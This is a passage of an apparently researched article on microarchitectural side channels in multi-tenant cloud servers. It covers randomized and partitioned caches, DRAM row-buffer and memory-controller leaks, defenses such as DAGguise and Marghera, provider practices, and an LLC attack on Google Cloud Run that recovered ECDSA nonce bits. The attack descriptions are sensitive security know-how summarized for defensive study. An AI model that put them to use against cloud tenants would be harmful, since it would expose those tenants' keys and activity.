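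Both sides can be right, because telling two chosen keys apart when everything else is held constant is much easier than working out an unknown key. The observer can average away the noise and needs only one consistent difference. *CacheFX* (2022), a framework for comparing secure caches, uses the easier task as its measure. It found that on a fully associative cache, an occupancy attack needed significantly fewer encryptions to tell two keys apart than an attack using eviction sets. Nobody has yet shown that an observer can recover an AES key from a correctly simulated MIRAGE, but occupancy carries some information about the key.

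The more realistic danger for a cloud tenant is that another tenant on the same hardware will identify the tenant's running program or open web page. The attacker needs only a rough measure of cache use over time, and SassCache is the only one of these designs that is meant to hide it.

### Adding partitions back

SassCache is based on ScatterCache, but each security domain's secret function maps addresses to only part of the cache. With the recommended setting, a domain can reach about 63% of the cache. Any two domains must therefore share at least 26% of it, so the design weakens the occupancy signal but doesn't eliminate it. The weakening was enough to defeat every attack that Chakraborty and colleagues tried.

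A program in SassCache gives up more than a third of the cache even when no other tenant needs the space. In simulations by Chakraborty and colleagues with random replacement, SassCache had 13.9% more LLC misses than an ordinary cache, compared with about 1% more for CEASER-S and ScatterCache and no increase for MIRAGE. The gap grew to 69% when they compared SassCache with an ordinary cache that used a different replacement policy. None of the five designs matched an ordinary cache's performance while resisting both conflict and occupancy attacks. They suggested a randomized cache with partitions that change size, so that only sensitive programs would need a restricted share. Such a design would also have to control what the resizing reveals.

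Saileshwar and Qureshi suggested combining MIRAGE with fixed partitions. Since any tag in MIRAGE can point to any data slot, the cache could give each tenant a certain number of slots without dividing the sets or ways. Each tenant's new lines would replace only that tenant's existing lines. This would allow finer divisions than DAWG's 16, but Saileshwar and Qureshi left the design for future work.

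Other researchers have concentrated on the overhead. Maya Cache (2024) is a fully associative design meant to need less storage. Avatar Cache (2026), which Qureshi helped design, can change its organization to provide security on demand. Czerny and colleagues (2026) propose a secure LLC that is meant to be faster, using a method they call spatial windows.

### The cost in real hardware

Almost all of these performance figures come from simulators, which assume that a randomized cache can run at the same clock speed as an ordinary one. Wang, Kosak and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Caches in Hardware*, tested this assumption by building four of the designs into a complete processor. They ran an open-source RISC-V core with a 2 MB LLC on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. The processor was fast enough to run whole benchmark programs, averaging 290 billion instructions each, whereas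 simulations usually cover a few billion at most.

In CEASER-S, the main delay came from comparing every incoming request with the lines being moved. In MIRAGE, it came from checking many more tags and updating them more often, which reduced the clock speed by 35%. Spreading the encryption over two or three clock cycles, as designers had planned, kept the ciphers from being the main obstacle to a high clock speed.

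Wang and colleagues then redesigned three of the caches. They made CEASER-S stop accepting requests while it moves lines, and gave MIRAGE and SassCache more clock cycles per access. ScatterCache had lost only about 1% of its clock speed, so they left it alone. The table gives the overall loss of speed compared with an ordinary cache, including the effect of the slower clock:

| Design | SPEC programs, first version | SPEC programs, redesigned | Graph programs, redesigned | Extra chip area |
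|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScatterCache | 3.9% | – | 7.1% (first version) | 1.1% |
| SassCache | 11.5% | 6.8% | 14.3% | 1.1% |
| CEASER-S | 18.9% | 9.0% | 11.5% | 2.1% |
| MIRAGE | 34.9% | 13.4% | 15.5% | 14.1% |

MIRAGE's 13.4% slowdown is far more than the 2% from simulation. It may not carry over to a commercial server processor, whose cache would have more stages and whose engineers could spend years on the design. The test processor also had only one or two cores. The ranking of the designs by speed is still informative. The one with the strongest protection against conflict attacks was the slowest, and researchers have already found practical ways to build eviction sets for the fastest, ScatterCache.

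In the redesigned CEASER-S and MIRAGE, more than half of the performance loss still comes from a slower clock. Processors with randomized caches also complete less work per clock cycle, mainly because encryption adds time to every LLC access. When Wang and colleagues added three clock cycles to each access of the ordinary cache, without randomizing it, the processor completed almost as little work per cycle as with ScatterCache and MIRAGE. Extra misses mattered much less, except in SassCache. Programs that rarely use the LLC therefore lose little work per cycle, though the slower clock affects them too. Both slowdowns are always present, even on a machine with no other tenants.

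Chakraborty and colleagues state that none of the five designs they tested is used in a commercial product. In late 2026, Wang and colleagues still described the practical deployment of randomized caches as "largely unexplored". Intel's processors use a hash to choose an LLC slice, but it is no substitute for a randomized cache because it is fixed and has no secret key.

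## What must be divided besides the cache on a server CPU?

A cache partition protects only the accesses that the cache can serve. When a tenant's read misses in the last-level cache, the request continues to main memory through wiring, queues and memory chips that other tenants also use, and their traffic can delay it at almost every step. Partitioning the cache can add to this traffic, because a tenant misses more often when it has less cache.

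### From the LLC to a row of memory

If the victim reads line 46 and none of its caches hold that line, the request first crosses the interconnect, where an observer's traffic can delay it, as in the ring attack. On a server with two processors, the request may also cross the link between them, because each processor has its own memory but can read the other's.

The memory controller then queues the request for one channel, a set of wires that leads to a group of memory modules containing DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) chips. Chips that handle a request together form a rank, and each rank typically has 8 or 16 banks, which can work in parallel. All the requests on a channel wait in its queue and take turns on its wires, even if they go to different banks.

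A bank stores its data in rows, typically of 8 KB, and can send data only from its row buffer, which holds one row at a time. The row in the buffer is called the open row. If line 46 is in the open row, the bank can send it immediately, which is called a row hit. If a different row is open, the bank must first close it and copy the right row into the buffer. This is called a row conflict, and it takes longer.

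Deutsch, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *DAGguise*, work out what an observer would see if it kept reading from one row of a simplified memory. A read takes *n* cycles when nobody else is using the memory:

| Victim's request at that moment | Observer's read takes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | *n* | – |
| To a different bank | *n* plus a small delay | Wait in the queue and on the wires |
| To the same bank and row | 2*n* | Wait for the victim's request to finish |
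| To the same bank, different row | 2*n* plus a small delay | The bank also has to change rows |

The observer can therefore learn when the victim used main memory, and whether it used the observer's own bank and row. Wang, Ferraiuolo and Suh demonstrated both side and covert channels of this kind in *Timing channel protection for a shared memory controller* (2014). One victim was an RSA decryption program whose memory traffic depended on the number of 1 bits in its private key. Estimating that number narrows the search for the key but does not directly reveal it.

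Unlike delays in the queue and on the wires, which are momentary, a DRAM row can stay open until someone requests another row in that bank or the DRAM refreshes its contents. An observer can therefore check it after the victim has finished.

### Spying through the row buffer

Pessl, Gruss and colleagues (2015), in *DRAMA*, showed that row buffers leak information even between tenants on different physical processors. They first had to work out which addresses share a bank, because Intel does not publish this. On some machines they probed the wires of the memory modules with an oscilloscope. They also did it with software alone, by timing alternating accesses to two addresses, which are slow when the addresses are in different rows of one bank. On every system they tested, each bit of the bank number was either a single address bit or the XOR of several.

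They then built a covert channel on a server with two Xeon processors. The sender signaled a 1 by repeatedly opening other rows in a bank that the receiver was reading, which slowed the receiver's reads. With the sender and receiver in separate VMs on separate processors, the channel carried 596 kilobits per second, and 0.4% of the bits were wrong. This rate is about the same as that of the LLC channel that Liu and colleagues built on their server, which worked only within one processor.

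The side channel depends on how the controller spreads pages over rows. On the Xeon server, one 8 KB row holds 512-byte pieces of 16 different pages, so two tenants can have data in the same row without being able to read each other's pages. The observer opens a different row, waits, and then times a read of its own piece of the shared row. If the read is fast, the victim has probably opened that row in the meantime. This attack resembles Flush+Reload but needs no shared memory.

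Pessl and colleagues used it to detect keystrokes in Firefox's address bar. Over 80 seconds on an otherwise idle machine, they detected all 40 keystrokes with no false alarms. In a second test, someone opened and closed tabs in a text editor 50 times each. The observer missed one event and reported one that had not happened. When other programs competed for its core, it detected only nine events.

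The side-channel tests are weaker evidence about cloud servers than the covert channel, because both ran on a laptop with one dual-core processor. The observer also searched 7 GB of its own memory, on a machine with 8 GB, to find rows it shared with the browser. A cloud tenant seldom holds such a large share of a server's memory.

Pessl and colleagues wrote that making every DRAM access take the same time would slow memory unacceptably. They suggested giving each VM its own processor and only the memory attached to it, but this turns one large server into several small ones.

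### Separate memory and fixed time slots

A provider can also divide memory more finely by choosing physical pages, as in page coloring. In *Avoiding Information Leakage in the Memory Controller with Fixed Service Policies*, Shafiee, Gundu and colleagues (2015) consider a processor with four channels and eight ranks on each. Up to four tenants can each have their own channel, so that they share no queue, wires or banks. Up to 32 tenants can each have their own rank, but those on the same channel still compete for its queue and wires. More than 32 tenants have to share ranks, though each can have its own banks. Dividing memory this way also limits how much memory each tenant can have, since a rank holds a few gigabytes.

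Tenants that share a memory channel can take turns using it. Wang and colleagues proposed temporal partitioning, in which the memory controller serves one security domain at a time, in turns of, for example, 96 nanoseconds. A request that started late in a turn would still be running when the next domain's turn began, so the controller accepts no new requests in the last 65 nanoseconds. If the domains have separate banks, this dead time falls to 12 nanoseconds. With eight domains, a request that just misses its turn waits at least 7 × 96 = 672 nanoseconds.

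Shafiee and colleagues' design, Fixed Service, shortened the wait by giving each domain a slot for a single request. If a domain has nothing to send, the memory controller issues a dummy request. It also closes the row after every request, so there are no row hits and every request takes the same steps. An observer's slots therefore come at the same times regardless of what other domains do.

The slots must be far enough apart that requests never collide. In the memory that Shafiee and colleagues simulated, sending a 64-byte line takes four memory cycles and switching to another rank takes two, so transfers must start at least six cycles apart. Each request also sends two commands over a shared set of wires. A read sends them 22 and 11 cycles before its data, and a write sends them 16 and 5 cycles before. If slots were six cycles apart, a read right after a write would have to send its first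 command in the same cycle as the write's. Seven cycles is the smallest gap that avoids all such collisions.

With eight tenants, each in its own rank, a full round takes 8 × 7 = 56 cycles, and each tenant's data occupies the wires for four of them. If all eight are busy, the channel carries data for 32 of 56 cycles, or 57% of the time. If only one is busy, it still gets just one slot per round:

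4 ÷ 56 ≈ 7% of the channel's peak bandwidth

The simulated memory could carry 12.8 GB per second at its peak, so the busy tenant gets at most 0.91 GB per second while its seven neighbors do nothing. The controller cannot give it their unused slots, because its speed would then reveal how busy they were. Tenants that share ranks or banks need longer gaps:

| What each of eight tenants has | Gap between transfers | Channel use if all are busy | Most that one tenant can get |
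|---|---|---|---|
| Its own rank | 7 cycles | 57% | 0.91 GB/s |
| Its own banks in a shared rank | 15 cycles | 27% | 0.43 GB/s |
| No memory of its own | 43 cycles | 9% | 0.15 GB/s |

The last gap is so long because consecutive requests might be for different rows of the same bank. Shafiee and colleagues reduced it to 15 cycles by dividing the banks into three groups and letting each tenant use only one group in each round. Tenants with adjacent slots always have different groups, so their requests cannot go to the same bank. Another tenant can use the same group only after 45 cycles.

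In eight-core simulations, Fixed Service with separate ranks reduced throughput by 27% compared with an ordinary memory controller, while the best version of temporal partitioning reduced it by 57%. Without any division of memory, the reductions were about 60% and 80%, respectively. Dummy requests made up 36% of the traffic under Fixed Service with separate ranks. To check for leaks, the researchers ran a benchmark program alongside seven programs that used no memory and then alongside seven that used it heavily. The benchmark's progress differed clearly between the two cases with the ordinary controller but was identical with Fixed Service.

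### Disguising the victim's traffic

DAGguise, by Deutsch and colleagues, uses a small circuit called a shaper instead of fixed slots. The shaper sits between the LLC and the memory controller and releases a protected program's requests in a pattern that can be public, delaying real requests or inserting fake ones as needed.

Suppose a memory access takes 100 cycles, and a program waits 100 cycles after each access if a secret bit is 0, or 200 cycles if it is 1. The public pattern sets the wait at 150 cycles. If the bit is 0, the shaper delays each request by 50 cycles. If the bit is 1, the program sometimes has no request ready in time, so the shaper sends a fake one. In both cases, a request reaches the controller every 250 cycles, and the observer cannot tell which requests are real.

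An earlier design, Camouflage, controlled only how often each interval between memory requests occurred. Either order of a 200-cycle and a 400-cycle interval met its target, so the order could still reveal something about the program. DAGguise sets in advance both the order of the intervals and the bank that each request uses.

The shaper starts each wait when the previous request finishes, so it sends the protected program's requests less often when a busy neighbor delays them. In one example, the interval between them grows from 250 to 325 cycles. The neighbor can use the freed bandwidth, which Fixed Service would not allow.

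On a simulated two-core machine with one protected program, DAGguise reduced average performance by 10% compared with an ordinary controller. Performance was still 6% better than under a version of Fixed Service that needs no division of memory. The unprotected program ran 20% faster than under Fixed Service, while the protected one ran 7% slower. With eight cores and four protected programs, the loss grew to 34%, so shaping slows the machine considerably when many tenants need it.

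Deutsch and colleagues used an automated solver to prove that, under DAGguise, an observer's read times do not depend on the victim's requests. The proof covers a simplified controller that handles requests in order and takes two cycles for each. DAGguise does not hide how long the protected program takes to finish.

New features can undermine such designs. In a Rowhammer attack, a program opens the same memory rows so often that bits flip in adjacent rows. Memory systems counter this with preventive actions, which take time. *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) shows that these delays create covert and side channels. DAGguise does not close them as designed, although the paper describes it as adaptable.

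### Why bandwidth limits do not stop the leak

Fixed Service and DAGguise both require a new memory controller. Many existing servers can limit how much memory traffic a tenant generates, for example with Intel's Memory Bandwidth Allocation (MBA), a companion to CAT. This reduces a neighbor's interference, but the interference still depends on what the neighbor is doing. Requests from two tenants can still contend for the same queue or bank, and an observer can detect the delay by timing its own requests.

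According to Shafiee and colleagues, such quality-of-service features leak information because they let a tenant's allocation change with its needs and let one tenant use resources that another leaves idle. Fixed Service forbids both, although they help performance.

Limits on total bandwidth do not even control interference very well. Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, point out that a bank needs about 47 nanoseconds between requests for different rows on the Intel desktop they tested. If every request goes to a different row of one bank, the whole memory system can deliver only:

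64 bytes ÷ 47 nanoseconds ≈ 1.36 GB per second

The same machine's peak is 34.1 GB per second. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, three programs writing to one memory bank slowed a fourth 88-fold while together using less than 440 MB per second. A limit on total traffic would guarantee good performance only if an operator set it below what a single bank can deliver, which would waste most of the memory's bandwidth.

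Sullivan and colleagues therefore built a regulator that gives each group of cores a separate budget for every bank. They added it to an open-source RISC-V chip design and ran the modified design on an FPGA-based simulator. The regulator counts each group's requests to each bank and, when a group has used up its budget, blocks further requests to that bank until the next period. A budget of 53 MB per second per bank limited the slowdown of a protected program to between 10% and 13%. On average, the regulated programs ran 5.74 times as fast as they did under an equally strict limit on total traffic.

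The regulator is for real-time systems, which need predictable speed, and its designers do not present it as a defense against spying. A budget of 53 MB per second still allows about 830 reads from every bank in each one-millisecond period, and an observer could time all of them. A 10% slowdown, though tolerable for performance, also signals that a neighbor is active.

Quality-of-service controls can help an attacker who operates them. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* responds to research in which a malicious hypervisor used cache and bandwidth controls to spy on VMs protected by SEV-SNP, an AMD feature meant to shield a VM from its hypervisor. AMD considers these attacks outside the scope of SEV-SNP's protections and advises programmers to write code whose timing does not depend on secrets.

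### Marghera

To isolate two tenants completely, a provider needs a list of everything they share and a way to divide it all at once. Marghera, a Microsoft research system presented in *Principled Microarchitectural Isolation on Cloud CPUs* (Volos, Fournet and colleagues, 2024), attempts this on an existing server processor, the AMD EPYC 7543P. It is based on "isolation contracts", each of which describes how to divide one processor model's logical processors and memory into groups that cannot leak information to each other through shared hardware.

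The hypervisor uses the contract to choose logical processors and physical pages for each tenant. Marghera divides only the structures that tenants share, using a hardware control if there is one and memory coloring if not. Simpler coloring schemes can also divide a core's private L2 cache, for no benefit.

To write the contract, the researchers first worked out which logical processors share each cache, coherence directory and DRAM bank. Including the directories avoids the gap that CAT leaves. They then reverse-engineered the functions that map each address to a location in these structures, including some that nobody outside AMD had known.

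### Choosing colors for several structures

*Gaussian Elimination of Side-channels* (Hofmann, Fournet and colleagues, 2024) separately treats the mathematical problem of finding colors that work for several structures at once. Suppose a machine has eight pages, numbered 0 to 7, and the three bits of a page number are *a*, *b* and *c*. The two bits *a* XOR *b* and *c* select one of four groups of cache sets, while *a* and *b* select one of four memory banks.

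Coloring by *c* gives one tenant the even pages and the other the odd pages. The first then uses cache groups 0 and 2 and the second uses groups 1 and 3, so the cache is secure. But both tenants' pages are spread over all four banks. Coloring by *a* XOR *b* separates them in both structures:

| Tenant | *a* XOR *b* | Pages | Cache groups | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 0 | 0, 1, 6, 7 | 0, 1 | 0, 3 |
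| Observer | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3 | 1, 2 |

This works because *a* XOR *b* can be calculated from either the cache group or the bank alone, whereas *c* cannot be calculated from the bank. To separate tenants in every structure they share without leaving memory unused, a color has to pass this test for each one, so each additional structure can reduce the number of colors.

Hofmann and colleagues developed efficient algorithms for finding suitable colors when the functions consist of XORs, as most do on current processors. Their method spreads each tenant's pages evenly over the structures reserved for that tenant. They also developed algorithms for working out unknown XOR functions.

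### The Hyper-V prototype

Microsoft built Marghera into a research version of Hyper-V, its hypervisor, and tested it with small test programs and typical cloud workloads. The EPYC 7543P consists of several chiplets, small pieces of silicon that each hold a group of cores and the LLC they share. Microsoft's *Preventing side-channels in the cloud* reports two ways of dividing it:

| Each tenant receives | Overhead |
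|---|---|
| Whole chiplets, each with a nearby DRAM channel | Less than 2% |
| Whole chiplets, with memory colored in 2 MB pages | Up to 4% |

Either method keeps tenants from sharing an LLC, so coloring does not have to divide it. This helps explain how Marghera can use 2 MB pages, which are too large to color an LLC like the one in the server that Liu and colleagues attacked. Bank numbers can depend on higher address bits. For example, on the Xeon server that Pessl and colleagues studied, two of the four bits that select a bank within a rank came entirely from address bits 21 to 26, which a system controls even with 2 MB pages.

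Giving each tenant its own memory channel should also be more secure than giving each its own banks, since tenants with different banks on one channel would still share its queue and wires. Microsoft says the prototype eliminates all the side channels its researchers identified, though others may remain. The low overheads also depend on large allocations. If every tenant needs at least one chiplet, the processor cannot serve more tenants at once than it has chiplets, and a customer who wants only one or two cores would leave the rest of a chiplet idle. Hofmann and colleagues propose designs for future processors that could isolate many more tenants.

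Microsoft's researchers consider the need for reverse engineering the main obstacle to wider use. They studied a single processor model and acknowledge that reverse engineering is incomplete and does not scale to the many models in a cloud provider's data centers. Any structure they missed would remain shared without anyone knowing. They want processor makers to supply the isolation schemes instead, through an interface that the hypervisor can read. When they published the work, Microsoft said it was already developing such schemes with manufacturers for future processors.

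Automated testing could reveal some of the structures that an isolation scheme fails to divide. The tool in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) generates test programs that run across security domains, such as two VMs, and looks for leaks between them that a model of expected leaks does not predict. Such testing can find flaws in an isolation scheme, but it cannot prove that the scheme covers everything.

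Microsoft's *Project Venice* describes Marghera as part of a larger effort whose main use case is confidential computing. There, the hardware encrypts a tenant's memory so that even the cloud provider cannot read it. But Marghera relies on the provider's hypervisor to assign logical processors and pages correctly, so a tenant that does not trust the hypervisor would also need a way to verify those assignments.

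## How much of this have cloud providers deployed?

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud all keep tenants from running on the same core at the same time, which protects the private L1 and L2 caches. Their public documents describe no comparable boundary inside the last-level cache (LLC).

### Separate cores

The most detailed account is AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, which covers EC2, the service that rents out VMs, called instances. Most instances have fixed resources, which AWS reserves for them as long as they run. A c5.4xlarge, for example, has 32 GiB of memory and eight cores, which appear as 16 virtual CPUs (vCPUs) because SMT lets each core run two threads. Even the smallest instance gets a whole core, so instances never share an L1 cache, and only A1 instances share an L2 cache, which is also their LLC. Instances never share memory pages,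 which rules out Flush+Reload between them.

AWS also rents cheaper "burstable" instances, such as the T3 type, for programs that are idle most of the time. Two of these instances may run on the same core, one after the other. At each switch, the hypervisor clears the state that the previous instance left in the core. An instance may also resume on a different core, which makes it harder for an observer to keep observing the same victim.

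Azure relies on HyperClear, a set of defenses in Microsoft's Hyper-V hypervisor that includes core scheduling. The scheduler sorts virtual processors into groups and lets only members of one group use a core at any moment (Faggioli, 2019). If a VM has just one thread ready to run, the core's second thread stays idle, even when other VMs are waiting. This wastes some capacity, but switching SMT off can waste more. Faggioli gives one case in which a four-core machine ran faster without SMT and another in which it ran 30% slower.

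Fernandes writes in the Linux kernel's documentation that core scheduling stops some attacks between the two threads of a core, but only switching SMT off stops them all. HyperClear therefore also flushes the state left in a core and gives each virtual processor a separate address space in the hypervisor. Microsoft says this protects the resources inside a core, including its buffers, predictors and private caches. It regards attacks through shared structures such as the coherence directory as an emerging threat. Marghera is research to prepare for those attacks and is not part of Azure's announced defenses.

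Google has published less detail. It promises in *CPU platforms* that vCPUs that appear to an instance as separate cores never share a physical core, but this promise doesn't cover vCPUs belonging to different tenants. Several of Google's machine series, such as C4A and H3, have one vCPU per core, so two tenants cannot run on one core simultaneously. The clearest statement about the other series dates from 2018, when Intel disclosed L1TF, a flaw that let one VM read another's data from a shared L1 cache. ServeTheHome, a trade publication, reported that Google and Microsoft both said their schedulers did not put different VMs on the two threads of a core.

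Giving each VM its own cores does not prevent every leak within a core, because the hypervisor runs on the same cores as its VMs. VUSec, a security research group in Amsterdam, combined L1TF with a weak form of Spectre to attack Google Cloud from inside a VM. The attack revealed which other VMs were on the machine and what they were running, and it extracted a web server's private key. SecurityWeek reported that Google supplied a separate machine for the tests and paid the researchers $151,515. On AWS, the same attack leaked only non-sensitive data from the host. AWS says it resists L1TF because its hypervisor's address space is isolated from the memory of customers' instances. Partitioning the LLC would not be enough to stop VUSec's attack, because it reads data directly instead of timing a neighbor's cache use.

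### Filling a whole L3 cache

On most servers, the last-level cache (LLC) is the third-level (L3) cache. AWS writes that some instance sizes "can share some last level cache lines non-simultaneously", but doesn't explain what this means in practice.

Any shared cache fits that description at the level of a single location, because each location can hold only one line at a time. Non-simultaneous sharing does not prevent Prime+Probe unless AWS does something more, such as emptying part of the LLC before another tenant can use it.

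A customer can avoid sharing an L3 cache by choosing a large enough instance. AWS shows each instance the processor's real layout, including which cores share an L3, so a customer can check which instance size uses all of those cores. On a typical server with two Intel processors, an instance half the largest size fills one processor and shares its L3 with no other instance. Other processors have several smaller L3 caches. If each cache serves eight cores, an instance with eight cores, or 16 vCPUs with SMT, could be large enough.

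Unlike a Marghera tenant, an instance that has an L3 cache to itself may still share memory banks with another instance, which leaves it open to row-buffer attacks.

### Has anyone partitioned the LLC?

CATalyst showed in 2016 how a cloud provider could use CAT for security. Eight years later, Wieczorkiewicz and colleagues wrote that no cloud provider had made a major announcement about using CAT against side channels. The AWS, Microsoft and Google documents discussed here do not mention using CAT, page coloring or any other LLC partition to separate tenants in production.

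A provider could partition the LLC without announcing it, and its customers would have trouble noticing. A hypervisor often shows a VM the full size of the physical cache, even if the VM can use only part of it or has to compete for it (Tofigh, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *Optimizing CPU Cache Utilization in Cloud VMs with Accurate Cache Abstraction*). The VM also cannot see which physical pages hold its data, so it does not know their colors.

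Tofigh and colleagues built CacheX, a tool that measures the cache from inside a VM. It counts the lines needed to fill a set, which shows how many ways the VM can use. It then fills selected sets, waits, and counts how many of its lines have been evicted, which shows how heavily other VMs are using those sets. In tests on public clouds, contention for the LLC was often uneven and changed over time, so those VMs were sharing LLC space with neighbors. The tests do not rule out partitions elsewhere, and a provider that had partitioned a cache to improve performance could remove the partition at any time.

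### Why LLC shares are hard to sell

Customers choose how many cores and how much memory to rent, but not how much LLC. *Provisioning Differentiated Last-Level Cache Allocations to VMs in Public Clouds* (Shahrad, Elnikety and Bianchini, 2021) examines why, using data from Azure. The paper focuses on performance, but a provider partitioning the LLC for security would face most of the same problems.

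A provider does not know how much cache a VM needs. Most research systems decide how much to give a program by measuring its speed, for example in instructions per cycle. Speed is a less reliable guide in a public cloud, because the provider cannot see what a VM is doing, and a VM can complete many instructions while waiting for a lock. A tenant could also cause unnecessary cache misses to get more of the cache, leaving less for its neighbors.

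The hardware also limits how many cache shares a provider can sell. If each VM had five private ways, four VMs would use up a 20-way cache, even if the server still had free cores. Azure's scheduler already has to fit VMs of many sizes onto servers as tightly as possible. An LLC limit makes this harder, and the provider loses revenue on any cores the scheduler cannot fill.

To find out how much VMs were competing, Shahrad and colleagues defined a "resource competition factor". It compares the number of ways a VM can use with the number it would have if every core using those ways got an equal share. When all VMs share the entire cache, the definition simplifies to:

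competition = 1 − (the VM's cores ÷ all rented cores that share the cache)

A four-core VM that shares a cache with 36 other rented cores has a competition factor of 1 − 4/40 = 0.9. In every Azure cluster studied, roughly 70% to 80% of VMs had a factor above 0.8, meaning that if the cache was fully shared, neighbors held more than four fifths of the rented cores using it. Most of these VMs therefore had many neighbors that could in principle have observed them through the LLC.

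The researchers' proposed system, CacheSlicer, would let customers choose among three kinds of VM:

| Kind of VM | LLC allocation |
|---|---|
| Cache-sensitive | Private ways for as long as the VM runs |
| Standard | A share chosen to balance size against competition, with isolation where possible |
| Low-cost | Whatever ways remain, shared with other low-cost VMs |

CacheSlicer assigns cache ways with CAT and considers them when choosing a server for a new VM. Shahrad and colleagues added it to Azure's scheduler for their research and tested it with records of real VMs. It would let customers pay for a predictable cache without renting an entire server, as they had to in 2021. But as a security boundary, it would have CAT's weaknesses, including the shared coherence directory.

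### The attack on Google Cloud Run

Providers have had reasons to think LLC attacks would not work in a real cloud. In *7 ways we harden our KVM hypervisor at Google Cloud*, Honig and Porter (2017) called side-channel attacks "very impractical" on a service of Google's size. An attacker would need a VM on the same machine as the victim and a way to make the victim run the targeted encryption code. They advised customers to keep their cryptographic libraries up to date and noted that Google did not merge identical memory pages from different VMs.

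Two later studies tested these assumptions on Cloud Run, a Google service that runs customers' programs in containers and starts more copies as demand rises. Google Cloud promises "strict isolation between container instances" in *Cloud Run for multi-tenant platforms running untrusted code*. Each container runs in a sandbox that restricts its access to the rest of the system, but containers from different customers can run on the same machine.

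The first study, *Everywhere All at Once* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), came from the team that designed Untangle and examined how an attacker can get onto the victim's machine. They found that Cloud Run spreads a busy program over many machines, which an attacker can exploit to reach more victims. In three US data centers, they always shared a machine with at least one copy of the victim's program, and they reached 61% to 100% of the copies overall. In the largest data center, they had containers on 904 machines at once, out of at least 1,702, at an estimated cost of $23.

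The second study, Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud*, was about extracting a secret from there. Most Cloud Run machines had Intel processors with a non-inclusive LLC, so the observer monitored the coherence directory, as in the earlier directory attack. The main difficulty was noise from other tenants, which disrupted the search for eviction sets:

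| | Quiet laboratory machine | Cloud Run |
|---|---|---|
| Background accesses to one LLC set | 0.29 per millisecond | 11.5 per millisecond |
| Success rate of the best earlier search method | 98.8% | 56.0% |
| Average time for one search | 21 milliseconds | 512 milliseconds |

The noise was about the same between 3 and 5 a.m., perhaps because Google uses fewer machines when demand is low. At this rate, finding eviction sets for all 57,344 sets of a typical machine would have taken at least 14.6 hours, but Cloud Run stops a request after an hour at most. A faster search reduced the time to 2.4 minutes on average, with a median success rate of 99.1%. To find the target set, the researchers looked for the victim's regularly timed accesses among the random accesses of other tenants.

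The victim was a web service that signed messages with ECDSA, a digital signature scheme, using an old version of the OpenSSL library. ECDSA needs a new secret number, called a nonce, for every signature. Anyone who learns enough bits of several nonces can calculate the private key. The old OpenSSL code processed the nonce bit by bit and ran instructions from different cache lines for a 0 and a 1. The observer could make the service sign messages by sending it ordinary web requests.

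Zhao and colleagues tried the attack on 52 pairs of containers and detected a signal in 47, from which they recorded 470 signatures. They recovered a median of 81% of the 571 bits in each nonce, or about 460 bits, and 3% of the recovered bits were wrong. Once the observer was on the victim's machine, the attack took 19 seconds on average.

These results undermine both of Honig and Porter's reasons for considering such attacks impractical. Sharing a machine with the victim was cheap, and public web services often run their encryption code for anyone. But their advice about libraries still holds, because the attack depended on outdated code. The attack also assumed that the attacker knew how the victim's library was laid out in memory, which is realistic for public software. In a separate test where the attacker didn't know the target's position within a page, the search for the right cache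 set succeeded 74% of the time and took about three minutes.

The researchers attacked only their own containers and reported the nonce bits but not a reconstructed private key. They believe AWS and Azure may also be vulnerable, since the techniques should work on any modern Intel server with a non-inclusive LLC, but they tested neither. An AWS instance that has an L3 to itself would not share the directory that this attack monitored.

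The study also provides indirect evidence that Google was not partitioning the LLC between tenants on the Cloud Run machines. One tenant could find eviction sets for almost every set in the LLC, so Google was not using page coloring to confine tenants to different sets. The search that found them assumed that a tenant could fill all 11 ways of a set. A search with the same assumption failed when Wieczorkiewicz and colleagues switched on CAT, so Google was probably not using CAT to separate tenants either.

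Google classified the first study's findings as an abuse risk and assigned them to its Trust & Safety team. In *Modern Clouds*, a summary of a university talk, Zhao says that Google recognized the full attack as a critical-level bug and that its product team began a review. Zhao does not say whether Google changed anything as a result. Zhao, Morrison and colleagues wrote in *From Colocation to Exfiltration* (2025) that cloud vendors remained skeptical that such attacks were practical.

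### What the Nitro proof covers

In 2026, AWS made a stronger isolation claim, backed by a mathematical proof. Its Nitro Isolation Engine, a small part of the hypervisor, controls all access to VMs' memory, processor registers and devices, including access by the rest of the hypervisor. The engine runs on all instances that use AWS's Graviton5 processors.

Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, writes that the proof establishes that unauthorized parties cannot read or change a VM's private data, that each verified operation does what its specification requires, and that the code never has a runtime error or accesses memory incorrectly. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who worked on the proof, report that it consists of about 330,000 lines of definitions and proofs that the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL has checked. In 2026 the proof covered the main operations for creating, running and shutting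 down VMs, but not yet the management of some devices and interrupts.

The secrecy part of the proof shows a form of noninterference by comparing two runs, much as the proof for Composable Cachelets does. If the runs differ only in one VM's private data, an observer who sees the system's actions cannot tell them apart, except through information that the rules allow the VM to reveal. Whether this covers side channels depends on what the observer can see. If the model included how long every memory access took, the proof would have to show that a neighbor's cache use did not affect those times.

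Neither Saidi nor Chong and colleagues mention caches or timing when they describe what they proved. The proof also assumes that the hardware works correctly, but this does not exclude timing channels, because a correctly working shared cache still removes one tenant's line to make room for another's. Customers should therefore treat timing channels as outside the proof. AWS addresses them separately by reserving cores and flushing.

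### Renting the whole server

A customer who does not want to rely on any of this can rent an entire server. AWS Dedicated Instances and Dedicated Hosts run only one customer's instances on a physical machine at a time, and Google's equivalent is the sole-tenant node. Renting the whole server removes every channel between customers inside it, including those through the LLC, the directory, the memory controller and any structure that nobody has examined yet. It also works on existing hardware and requires no reverse engineering.

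It does not separate a customer's own instances from each other. This matters to companies that run other people's programs on rented servers, since their users may be strangers to one another.

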